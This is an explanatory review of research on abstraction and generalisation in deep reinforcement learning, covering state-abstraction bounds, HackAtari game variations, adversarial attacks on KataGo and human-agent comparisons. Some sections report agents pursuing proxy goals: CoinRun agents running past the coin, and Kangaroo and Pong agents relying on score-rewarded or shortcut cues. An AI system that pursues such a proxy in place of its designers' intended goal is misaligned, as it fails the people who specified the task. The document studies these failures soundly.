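With γ = 0.99, action values can be as high as 100, but the guarantee rules out no possible loss once the action values of merged states differ by 0.005. The guarantee for merging states with approximately equal rewards and transitions stops being informative even sooner, because it also weakens as the number of abstract states grows. Suppose there are 100 abstract states, γ = 0.9, and the merged states have identical rewards and transition probabilities that differ by at most 0.001. The corrected guarantee from Taïga and colleagues then allows a loss of 17.8, although the highest possible return is 10.

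These are worst cases, and Abel's experiments gave better results. In Taxi, a small task with a goal to reach, values of ε just above 0.02 reduced the number of states without reducing reward. Slightly higher values made the return collapse. Abel attributes this to the agent getting no reward once merging erases a distinction it needs to reach the goal. In the 100-state environment, which had many nearly optimal policies, the return declined gradually.

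### Where the abstraction comes from

The bounds assume that φ is already known. In Abel's experiments, the program computed the optimal action values and then used them to merge states, so it had to solve the task before simplifying it. Abel wants an abstraction to be easy to find, to speed up learning and to preserve a good policy, and shows that any two of these are trivial to achieve. Leaving every state as it is takes no effort and preserves the best policy, while merging everything into a single state takes no effort and makes learning instant. Grouping states by their best action gives a small state space and preserves the best policy, but it requires solving the task first. Meeting all three demands is hard, and Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the most compact abstraction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

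An agent that has to learn its own abstraction may therefore need as much experience to learn it as the abstraction saves, unless it can reuse the abstraction. Asadi and colleagues tested reuse in Puddle World, an environment with continuous positions where the goal is in one of four corners. They used solutions to three of the tasks to train a network to group positions that mostly required the same action. They report that a simple table-based algorithm could learn unseen tasks efficiently with these groups as its states, although the strong transfer setting would also count the experience used to solve the first three. Their theorem limits the loss in new states drawn from the training distribution, but it gives no guarantee for a goal in a new corner, which is the case that matters for transfer.

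This is a problem for the claim that weak abstraction causes low sample efficiency. A good abstraction reduces the experience an agent needs to learn a task, but acquiring one requires either experience of other tasks or built-in assumptions about what tends to be irrelevant, and an agent trained from scratch has neither.

### An accurate representation can still be slow to learn from

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that an agent might need an enormous number of episodes even if it starts with a good representation.

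Their hard case is a branching tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. In a tree with 21 levels, the agent makes 20 moves and reaches one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end points. One end point gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Without hints, an agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find the reward.

Now give the agent *d* features, meaning *d* numbers that describe each state and action. Assume that some weighted sum of these numbers predicts the value of every action to within a small error δ, and that such weights exist for every policy the agent might follow. This sounds like an excellent representation. Du and colleagues show that, even so, an algorithm that finds a policy within 0.5 of the best return with probability 0.9 may need a number of episodes at least proportional to

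$$\min\{\,|S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\,\}$$

where |S| is the number of states and H the number of levels. If δ is not too small for the number of features, this grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

The construction gives every state its own random direction in a space with many dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles to one another. If the weights point in the direction of the winning end point, the weighted sum is 1 there and close to 0 everywhere else, so accurate weights exist wherever the prize is. But the features don't depend on where the prize is, so they don't help find those weights. A formula in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) implies that about 11,000 features are enough to get the error down to 0.1 for all of the million or so end points.

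The theorem holds even when the agent is given the full layout of the tree, can jump to any state, and faces no randomness, so exploration in the usual sense is not the obstacle. Fitting the weights would take only a moderate amount of data if someone chose the right states to collect it from. Du and colleagues suggest that the agent lacks the information to choose those states. They prove a similar result for features from which a linear rule could pick the best action in every state, with a clear margin. With those same features, an agent that learns from an expert needs only a moderate number of demonstrations, which suggests that the difficulty comes from missing prior knowledge.

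Van Roy and Dong reply that the features in the hard case are uninformative, and that an agent can learn efficiently when the error is small relative to the number of features. They analyse a one-step version of the problem, where the agent picks from a long list of actions. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, their bound is about 2,800 trials to find an action within 0.25 of the best, even among a million actions. They reason that a few features can be that accurate only if they contain real information about the rewards. Neither side disputes the mathematics, and Du and colleagues cite the reply as evidence that their own threshold is about right.

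Bisimulation would make the tree easy. Within each level, it merges all the states from which the agent can no longer reach the prize. This leaves 41 abstract states, and an agent could test every move among them in fewer than 80 episodes. But only someone who already knew where the prize was could build that abstraction. The lower bound weakens any argument that an agent will learn quickly just because its network has a compact, accurate representation, but it doesn't show that good abstractions fail to help. The tree is also an extreme case, with no reward before the last step and no pattern in where the prize is hidden.

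### Fully observed, but not to this agent

Sample efficiency is only one of the three shortcomings. Ghosh and colleagues study generalisation, and their argument applies even when training goes perfectly.

The robot zookeeper's task is fully observed, because the map shows exactly where the otters are. But several ways of reading maps fit the training zoos equally well, and on a new map they may put the otters in different places. If they do, the robot doesn't know where the otters are, much like a robot whose view is blocked.

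Ghosh and colleagues call this situation an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's own ignorance. Let D be the agent's training experience, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given that experience, that the true task is M. At the start of each episode, chance picks a task M from this distribution. The agent acts in M until the episode ends, without being told which task it is. If the initial beliefs about possible tasks were correct, a policy's average return in this imaginary game equals its expected return at test time:

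$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right]$$

The best policy for the imaginary game is therefore the best one to use in a new zoo. Standard deep RL instead optimises the policy for the training zoos.

One experiment isolated the effect by turning image recognition into a sequential task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to pick the right label out of ten. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 times. The DQN trained on 10,000 pictures, and its replay memory was filled beforehand with every label for every picture, so that poor exploration could not explain the outcome. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit. Two variants matched the DQN in training but scored better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first attempt,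 and the other used a classifier with the same network design and tried the labels in order of confidence.

Suppose that an agent's first guess is right for 80% of pictures and that it has ten attempts at each picture. An agent that repeats its first guess makes ten wrong guesses on a fifth of the pictures, an average of 2.0 wrong guesses per picture. An agent that instead tries the other nine labels in random order halves this average. When its first guess is wrong, it makes four more wrong guesses on average, so its average over all pictures is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0.

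| After a wrong first guess | Average cost per picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 2.0 |
| Pick any of the ten labels at random each time | 1.3 |
| Try the other nine labels in random order | 1.0 |

All three agents have the same features and recognise the picture equally well. On a training picture that the network has memorised, the first guess is always right and no strategy loses any reward, so maximising training reward does not favour one strategy over another.

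The agent does much better here if it remembers what it has tried. If attempts are unlimited, an agent with no memory does best by picking each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is correct. In this example, it would pick the most likely label only 40% of the time and make four wrong guesses on average, compared with one for an agent that eliminates the labels it has tried.

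Adding randomness everywhere is not a general remedy either, because a good policy needs randomness only where the agent is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues imagine another tree, with a prize at either the far left or the far right. The best agent without memory tosses a coin at the top and keeps going in that direction, so it reaches the prize on half its attempts. If it also strays 10% of the time at each of ten lower forks, its success rate falls to 17%.

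The best policy under uncertainty is sometimes a mistake in every task the agent considers possible. Suppose that two worlds are equally likely, and one switch gives a reward of 1 in world A and -2 in world B, while another switch does the reverse. An agent with no memory that can't tell the worlds apart loses 0.5 on average by pressing either switch, so it should leave both alone, even though each world has one switch worth pressing. Looking through the windows is similar, because it is second best in any zoo whose map the robot can read.

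### Hedging with four networks

Nobody can compute P(M | D) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) to approximate it.

1. It draws four random samples from the training levels, with replacement, so that each sample misses some levels and repeats others.
2. It trains one policy on each sample with PPO.
3. It combines the four policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

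$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

4. During training, it penalises each policy for differing from the combination.

An agent at a fork in a maze can go only left or right. If all four policies choose left with 95% probability, so does their combination. If two choose left with 95% probability and the other two choose right with 95% probability, the combination picks each direction half the time. The agent therefore acts more randomly where the four policies disagree, and they are more likely to disagree in unfamiliar places.

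They tested LEEP on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. On unseen levels, it clearly outscored an ordinary PPO agent in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. When Maze had only 50 training levels, the PPO agent's return on unseen levels fell during training and ended up below that of the random policy it had started from. This did not happen with LEEP.

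Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the four policies worked less well than taking the maximum. So part of LEEP's gain comes from having several networks, and part from how the algorithm handles their disagreements. This supports the view that the objective is at fault, since the levels and the basic network design stayed the same. But the support is limited, because the researchers chose games already known for large generalisation gaps, and they call four samples a crude approximation. The penalty also affects what each network learns, so LEEP's networks may have had better features as well as a better way of handling uncertainty.

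### Does hedging itself need abstraction?

Ghosh and colleagues write that the difficulty "cannot be fully solved by choice of representations or functional inductive biases". The guessing task supports this claim for state abstraction. The picture is the same on every attempt, so φ(picture) is the same too, and any fixed rule from abstract states to labels will repeat a wrong guess. An abstraction would help only if it made the first guess right more often.

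That could still help a great deal. If better features raised the accuracy of the first guess from 80% to 90%, the average penalty for always repeating it would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, the same as for elimination. An abstraction can also remove the uncertainty altogether. In the coloured grid, an agent that ignores colour has nothing left to learn about a new colour scheme and no reason to hedge. In the terms of the epistemic POMDP, the abstraction has ruled out every candidate task where colour matters. The word "fully" in the quotation is therefore important, because hedging is valuable only for the errors that remain after the agent has generalised as well as it can.

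Defenders of Shanahan and Mitchell could argue that good hedging also depends on abstraction, in the conceptual sense. The rule "if a label has just failed, try a different one" applies to any label. An agent that had learned it only as separate habits for shirts and boots would still get stuck on a sandal. Similarly, the zookeeper has to recognise a new map as the kind it tends to misread. On this view the two diagnoses are compatible, because a better objective rewards the agent for learning the rule, and abstraction determines how widely the agent can apply it.

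The guessing experiment can't test this reply, because the researchers wrote the elimination rule into the agent. LEEP is better evidence, and it counts partly against the reply, because its hedging comes from disagreement among four ordinary networks, not from an explicit rule about failure. But its policies have no memory of earlier steps, so a LEEP agent in a maze may choose at random between two corridors, walk into a dead end, return to the fork and choose the same corridor again.

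## Tests on altered games and unusual opponents

A high game score shows that an agent acts well, but several different rules can produce the same actions. To find out which rule an agent follows, researchers change one element of the game so that the candidate rules would produce different actions, then test the agent zero-shot, without further training. If the score collapses when only one cue is removed, the policy probably relied on that cue. These tests can reveal reliance only on cues that researchers thought to change.

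### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Atari Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded positions every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore return most balls by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's.

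They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. PPO and DQN agents that had beaten it comfortably fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. Hiding a paddle also produces images unlike any in training, so the agents might have failed only because the screen looked unfamiliar. A second test partly addressed this possibility by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after returning the ball, so that its position no longer indicated the ball's height. The agents failed this version too.

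Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut in an agent they had built to have readable decisions. It uses a decision tree that compares named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the Atari screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more dependable signal. When they removed the opponent from this agent's inputs and retrained it, it could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. An extra reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

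Researchers had examined the networks of Pong agents for years without establishing this. They usually used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. But a saliency map shows only that the opponent's paddle matters, not how the network uses it. A good player might watch the paddle to aim past it, while an agent using the shortcut watches it to find the ball.

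Earlier saliency maps had suggested something different. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported that a strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle, and concluded that it had overfitted to its opponent. That conclusion was nearly right, but it was based on a saliency map rather than a test on an altered game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed claims of this kind and listed the claim that the agent ignored the ball among those nobody had tested experimentally.

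*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) used two hand-written opponents in training. One always followed the ball, and the other followed it only when it was approaching. Agents trained against the constant follower did better, often winning with the full 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper suggested that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, and judged them unsuitable for matches against people.

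Agents that learn a world model can have a similar gap in what they have learned. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduced five such agents with good Pong scores, froze their world models, and let a separate policy play inside each one. The models made mistakes about whether the ball was visible, how it moved and how it bounced. Each reproduction used a single training run, but similar errors appeared across the models.

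### HackAtari

Blüml and colleagues looked for the same weakness across many games. They used HackAtari, the collection where Delfosse and colleagues got their altered versions of Pong. By May 2025 it held more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. For the lazy opponent in Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value whenever the ball is heading for the agent.

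Many of the variations make a game easier. In Freeway, the cars stop, so the chicken no longer has to avoid moving traffic. The ice floes in Frostbite line up and stay still, and the monkeys and coconuts disappear from Kangaroo. Other variations change a colour, or move the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, which players may not notice.

The researchers tested six deep RL algorithms on 17 games. The algorithms were DQN, three later value-based methods (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, a policy-gradient method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Every agent had trained for the usual 200 million frames, only on the original game. Each then played 30 episodes of every version with sticky actions.

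For comparison, people recruited online played 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, although the paper elsewhere gives the number of participants as 134.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 games, and Blüml and colleagues report larger drops for the other algorithms. The table gives some of the raw scores, with the original game first and the altered game second.

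| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
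| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

Some of these collapses are hard to explain except as narrow habits. In a second variation of Freeway, the cars stop at the edge of the road. PPO scored 39 there but 8 when the cars stopped in other positions, whereas IMPALA scored 11 with the cars at the edge and 35 with them elsewhere. Each agent could cross in one arrangement and mostly failed in the other, so stationary cars as such are evidently not the problem.

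The relative drops also make the agents look worse than they are. IMPALA's average across the variations stayed above the reference score of professional game testers. In Breakout it lost three quarters of its advantage and still scored 76, while the participants averaged 10. In Pong the participants' scores could not fall far, since they started at −15 and the lowest possible score is −21. Judging by the raw scores, one of IMPALA's ten large drops was in Bowling, where it scored below random play even in the original game.

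The human side of the comparison also has weaknesses. All participants played the altered version last, so some of their improvement could come from half an hour of practice. They read a description of the game, and the change also appears on a sample instruction screen ("All cars are stopped"). The agents had neither form of help, and they lacked the participants' years of experience with other games and the world. The results still support the claim that the variations are mostly no harder for people, but they are weaker evidence that people and agents differ in how they form abstractions.

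Kangaroo needs a separate explanation. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that learned to punch had therefore learned what the game's score rewards. When the monkeys are removed, the agent loses its source of points. Its score of zero shows that it never learned a reliable way to reach the joey, which the reward gave it little incentive to learn.

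Blüml and colleagues infer from IMPALA's better results that network design matters more than the learning algorithm. They say in the main text that only IMPALA used a more complex network, but they report in an appendix that PPO also used an IMPALA-style image encoder. If the appendix is right, the network cannot be the whole reason why IMPALA held up in Pong and PPO did not.

### Objects in place of pixels

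Some agents in the study used an object-centric representation, which encodes a scene as separate objects. One group received masks marking where the objects were, and another received lists of object types and positions. If weak abstraction causes the failures, these agents should have failed less, because their designers had done part of the abstraction for them.

Agents that saw only black-and-white object masks resisted changes of colour. When the player's boxer turned red in Boxing, the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, while the mask agent scored 96 both times. In Breakout, a mask agent's score went from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball changed colour. The theory of state abstraction predicts this result, because the masks discard colour before learning begins and so a change of colour cannot affect the policy.

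The mask agent handled changes to the gameplay less well. When the ice floes in Frostbite stayed still, its score fell from 290 to 4, and in Kangaroo without hazards it scored nothing. But it kept most of its lead in Pong with the lazy opponent, going from 19 to 12. The agents that chose actions with decision trees did best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but they also failed several gameplay changes.

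The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the mask agents had trained on only 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual budget. Even so, it separates two meanings of "abstraction", ignoring irrelevant detail and knowing what objects are for. An encoding that ignores irrelevant detail fixes the failures such detail causes, but it does not supply the knowledge that floes are for jumping on whether or not they move.

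### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also fail while playing skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was meant to encourage. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck, dies or acts aimlessly.

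Their best-known example is CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a generated level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still handle obstacles in layouts it had never seen, so its skills had generalised.

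Counting how often an agent gets the coin understates the problem, because an agent running to the right will often touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, since both fit the training levels equally well. PPO trains a policy that picks actions and a critic that estimates the return. The critic gave high values to scenes near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall passable. A policy that maximised the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases.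 The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

A small change in the training data largely corrected the agent's behaviour. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often on the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. The resulting agent coped with coins anywhere, including the four fifths where it had never seen one. This was extrapolation by a standard agent with no special mechanism for forming concepts.

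Agents can keep relying on a shortcut even when some of their training contradicts it. In a maze game, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner goes to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

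In the other game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, earning a reward for each chest. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys happened more often than opening chests and was probably easier to learn, though it was never a perfect substitute.

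### Which goal an agent learns when several fit

Some tests have no correct answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Going to yellow things and going to lines had earned the same reward in training, so a person without instructions would also have to guess which was intended.

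Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically. They used PPO to train agents in small mazes, each with one goal object, such as a red cross, in one of three colours and four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps each, which gave 108 agents in the main analysis. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

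Nothing in the training reward says how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the formula predicts that the agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though nobody had trained them to have these preferences.

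The agents' preferences depended on which features stood out and on the order of training. Shape generally influenced them more than colour, with the cross the most influential feature and black the least. Order mattered because agents kept some attraction to the features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature beside it.

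Brown and Young's emphasis on shape conflicts with the earlier agent's choice of a yellow gem over a red line. The two experiments used different images, and the gem and the line may not be equally visible. Whether or not these differences explain the conflict, the results do not support a fixed preference for colour or for shape in deep RL agents.

They also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. It represents an agent with a few hidden variables and simulates how training on each goal would shift them, using gradient ascent on the chance of reaching it. The model was accurate even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. So when the reward doesn't determine which option an agent should prefer, training shapes that preference in a partly predictable way.

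### Rings of stones in Go

Go programs play far better than people, so they are a harder test for the view that agents only lack suitable data. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

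In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then capture the whole ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

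The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move and 72% when it used 10 million. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have used the attacker's method to beat several superhuman programs.

An earlier attack exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, and a simple hard-coded rule stopped it. The ring attack was harder to stop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each one.

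KataGo's developer created the first defence by starting some practice games from hand-written ring positions. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. In the second defence, attacker and defender took turns training over nine rounds, and 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker. Both defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for, but not against new ones.

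| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Offer of two stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

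In the first attack in the table, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids that capture. When KataGo searched more, this attack lost more of its effectiveness than ring attacks did.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, but a ring is a large-scale pattern. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks beat this program too. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose a bad rule.

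These results are better evidence for weak abstraction than any of the CoinRun results. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players see only slight differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against. The defended program had seen many rings and still failed on the next variety, which suggests that it learned particular kinds of ring rather than the general idea. However, a trained attacker searches for the worst case, while the CoinRun tests placed coins at random. An attacker trained against the cured CoinRun agent might also find levels where that agent fails.

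### No reason or no ability

The inference from a failed test to weak abstraction has a gap, which CoinRun makes plain. Let one policy follow the rule "go to the coin" and another the rule "go to the right end". In every training level the two take the same actions, so

$$R(\pi_{\text{coin}}, C_{\text{train}}) = R(\pi_{\text{right}}, C_{\text{train}}), \quad\text{but}\quad R(\pi_{\text{coin}}, C_{\text{test}}) > R(\pi_{\text{right}}, C_{\text{test}})$$

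More training on those levels can't favour the intended rule, because no experience in them distinguishes it from the other. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on something besides reward, such as which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this problem underspecification, and note that failure is unavoidable if the learning algorithm's biases don't happen to match what the designers intended.

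"Go right" is also a general rule, and the agent applied it to new levels with unfamiliar layouts and obstacles. Its abstraction was broad but left out the coin, so the error was not a lack of generality. A greater ability to abstract would not have helped the agent identify which rule the designers wanted, but a better objective might have. In the spirit of Ghosh and colleagues, an agent unsure which rule was right could have touched the coin on its way to the end, losing little time.

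In Pong, the opponent's paddle lags only slightly behind the ball, and the flickering ball is also an imperfect signal. The agent's failure when the opponent is hidden therefore shows that it relied on the opponent's paddle, but not whether it could have learned to follow the ball.

An agent may fail to learn the right concept because it cannot form it or because training gave it no reason to. To tell which, researchers have to add training examples where the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different actions, while keeping the network and algorithm the same. If a few such examples are enough, and the agent then handles new cases well beyond them, it had the ability all along. The CoinRun agent passes this test. The result for the cheese maze is less clear, because the agent kept going to the corner even when the cheese was no longer always there. Placing the cheese across a wider region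 during training largely fixed this, which suggests that the agent could learn the intended rule but that a shortcut learned early or easily is slow to unlearn.

Nobody has reported the corresponding experiment for most of HackAtari. Blüml and colleagues trained their agents only on the original games. One could train the same networks on Pong with a mixture of normal and lazy opponents, then test them against an invisible one. If the networks succeeded, it would mean that the original agents had lacked a reason to watch the ball. If they mastered every version in training but failed on each new one, the cause would be more basic than the choice of training games.

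Go comes nearest to that second outcome, but the evidence isn't decisive. The nine-round defender met rings from one line of attackers, each adapted from the last, so the rings may have been too alike to teach the general rule. Tseng and colleagues list both the lack of diversity in training and the defences' poor generalisation as gaps. A decisive experiment would train a defender on rings that vary widely in size, shape, position and contents, leave out one kind, and then train a new attacker limited to that kind. If the defender still lost to rings that a person would recognise after seeing a few others, narrow training data would no longer be a convincing explanation.

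## Comparisons with human players

People can learn a new game in minutes and cope when its details change. But, as in the HackAtari comparison, they bring years of experience that the agents lack. Their advantage could come from a better ability to abstract, or just from more prior knowledge. Some researchers have tried to separate these explanations by disguising a game so that people's knowledge is of little use. Others have built similar knowledge into an agent.

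### Children in the Animal-AI arena

The pillar task comes from *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022), which compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the agents from the 2019 competition on 40 tasks at ten levels of difficulty. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the levels that involved fetching food in an open arena and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did better on the other eight.

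Shanahan and Mitchell report that 42% of the children and none of the agents succeeded on the pillar task. The success rate among ten-year-olds was 60%, but there were only ten of them. Most of the children failed, although a six-year-old surely knows that a shove can knock something off a post. The children also did poorly at pushing a large hook to drag food out of a danger zone, yet infants can solve physical string-pulling tasks at about 42 weeks. A player can therefore have the right concept and still fail because the controls are unfamiliar or the view is awkward. The children's results fell into two loose groups, which were related to experience with joystick games, not age.

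The agents made some mistakes that look like weak abstraction. Recolouring the walls, floor and ceiling affected their scores on a simple food-fetching task. The two best agents ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. In one task, one of these two, the competition winner, circled on a ramp instead of looking for hidden food, but that error probably came from the extra reward for moving upwards used in its training.

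The comparison also favoured the children, who had twice as long for each task, could learn from one task to the next, and were unsupervised at home. The competition teams kept their training methods private, so it is unclear what the agents had practised. Voudouris and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to deep RL agents in general.

### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that disguised the objects or changed the controls or the direction of gravity, with the same underlying layout and rewards. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

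| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
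| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and sit among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 minutes |

Two versions combine changes. Adding decoys to the plain blocks slowed people by another 3.4 minutes, and making every platform and ladder look different slowed them by 2.9 minutes more than the disguised background alone. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as "distinct things are worth investigating" and "things that look alike behave alike", matter more than specific facts about keys or spikes.

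Dubey and colleagues checked whether the disguised games were simply harder to see by training a deep RL agent on a smaller version of the game. They used an algorithm that rewards curiosity because a standard one was not close to finishing the game after 10 million steps. Hiding the objects' meanings, adding decoys or disguising the background made no significant difference to the agent's performance, so these changes had not made the game harder for a learner without prior knowledge.

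These cues explain only part of the gap. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs to finish with normal pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones, while the agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Hiding the pictures' meaning therefore reduced people's lead from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding all the visual cues slowed people elevenfold. A slowdown of that size in the simpler game would still leave them more than 100 times as efficient as the agent.

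That remainder is not a measure of abstraction, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys and could expect the game to have a goal. The 20-minute average may also be too low, since many people gave up on that version. Some who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

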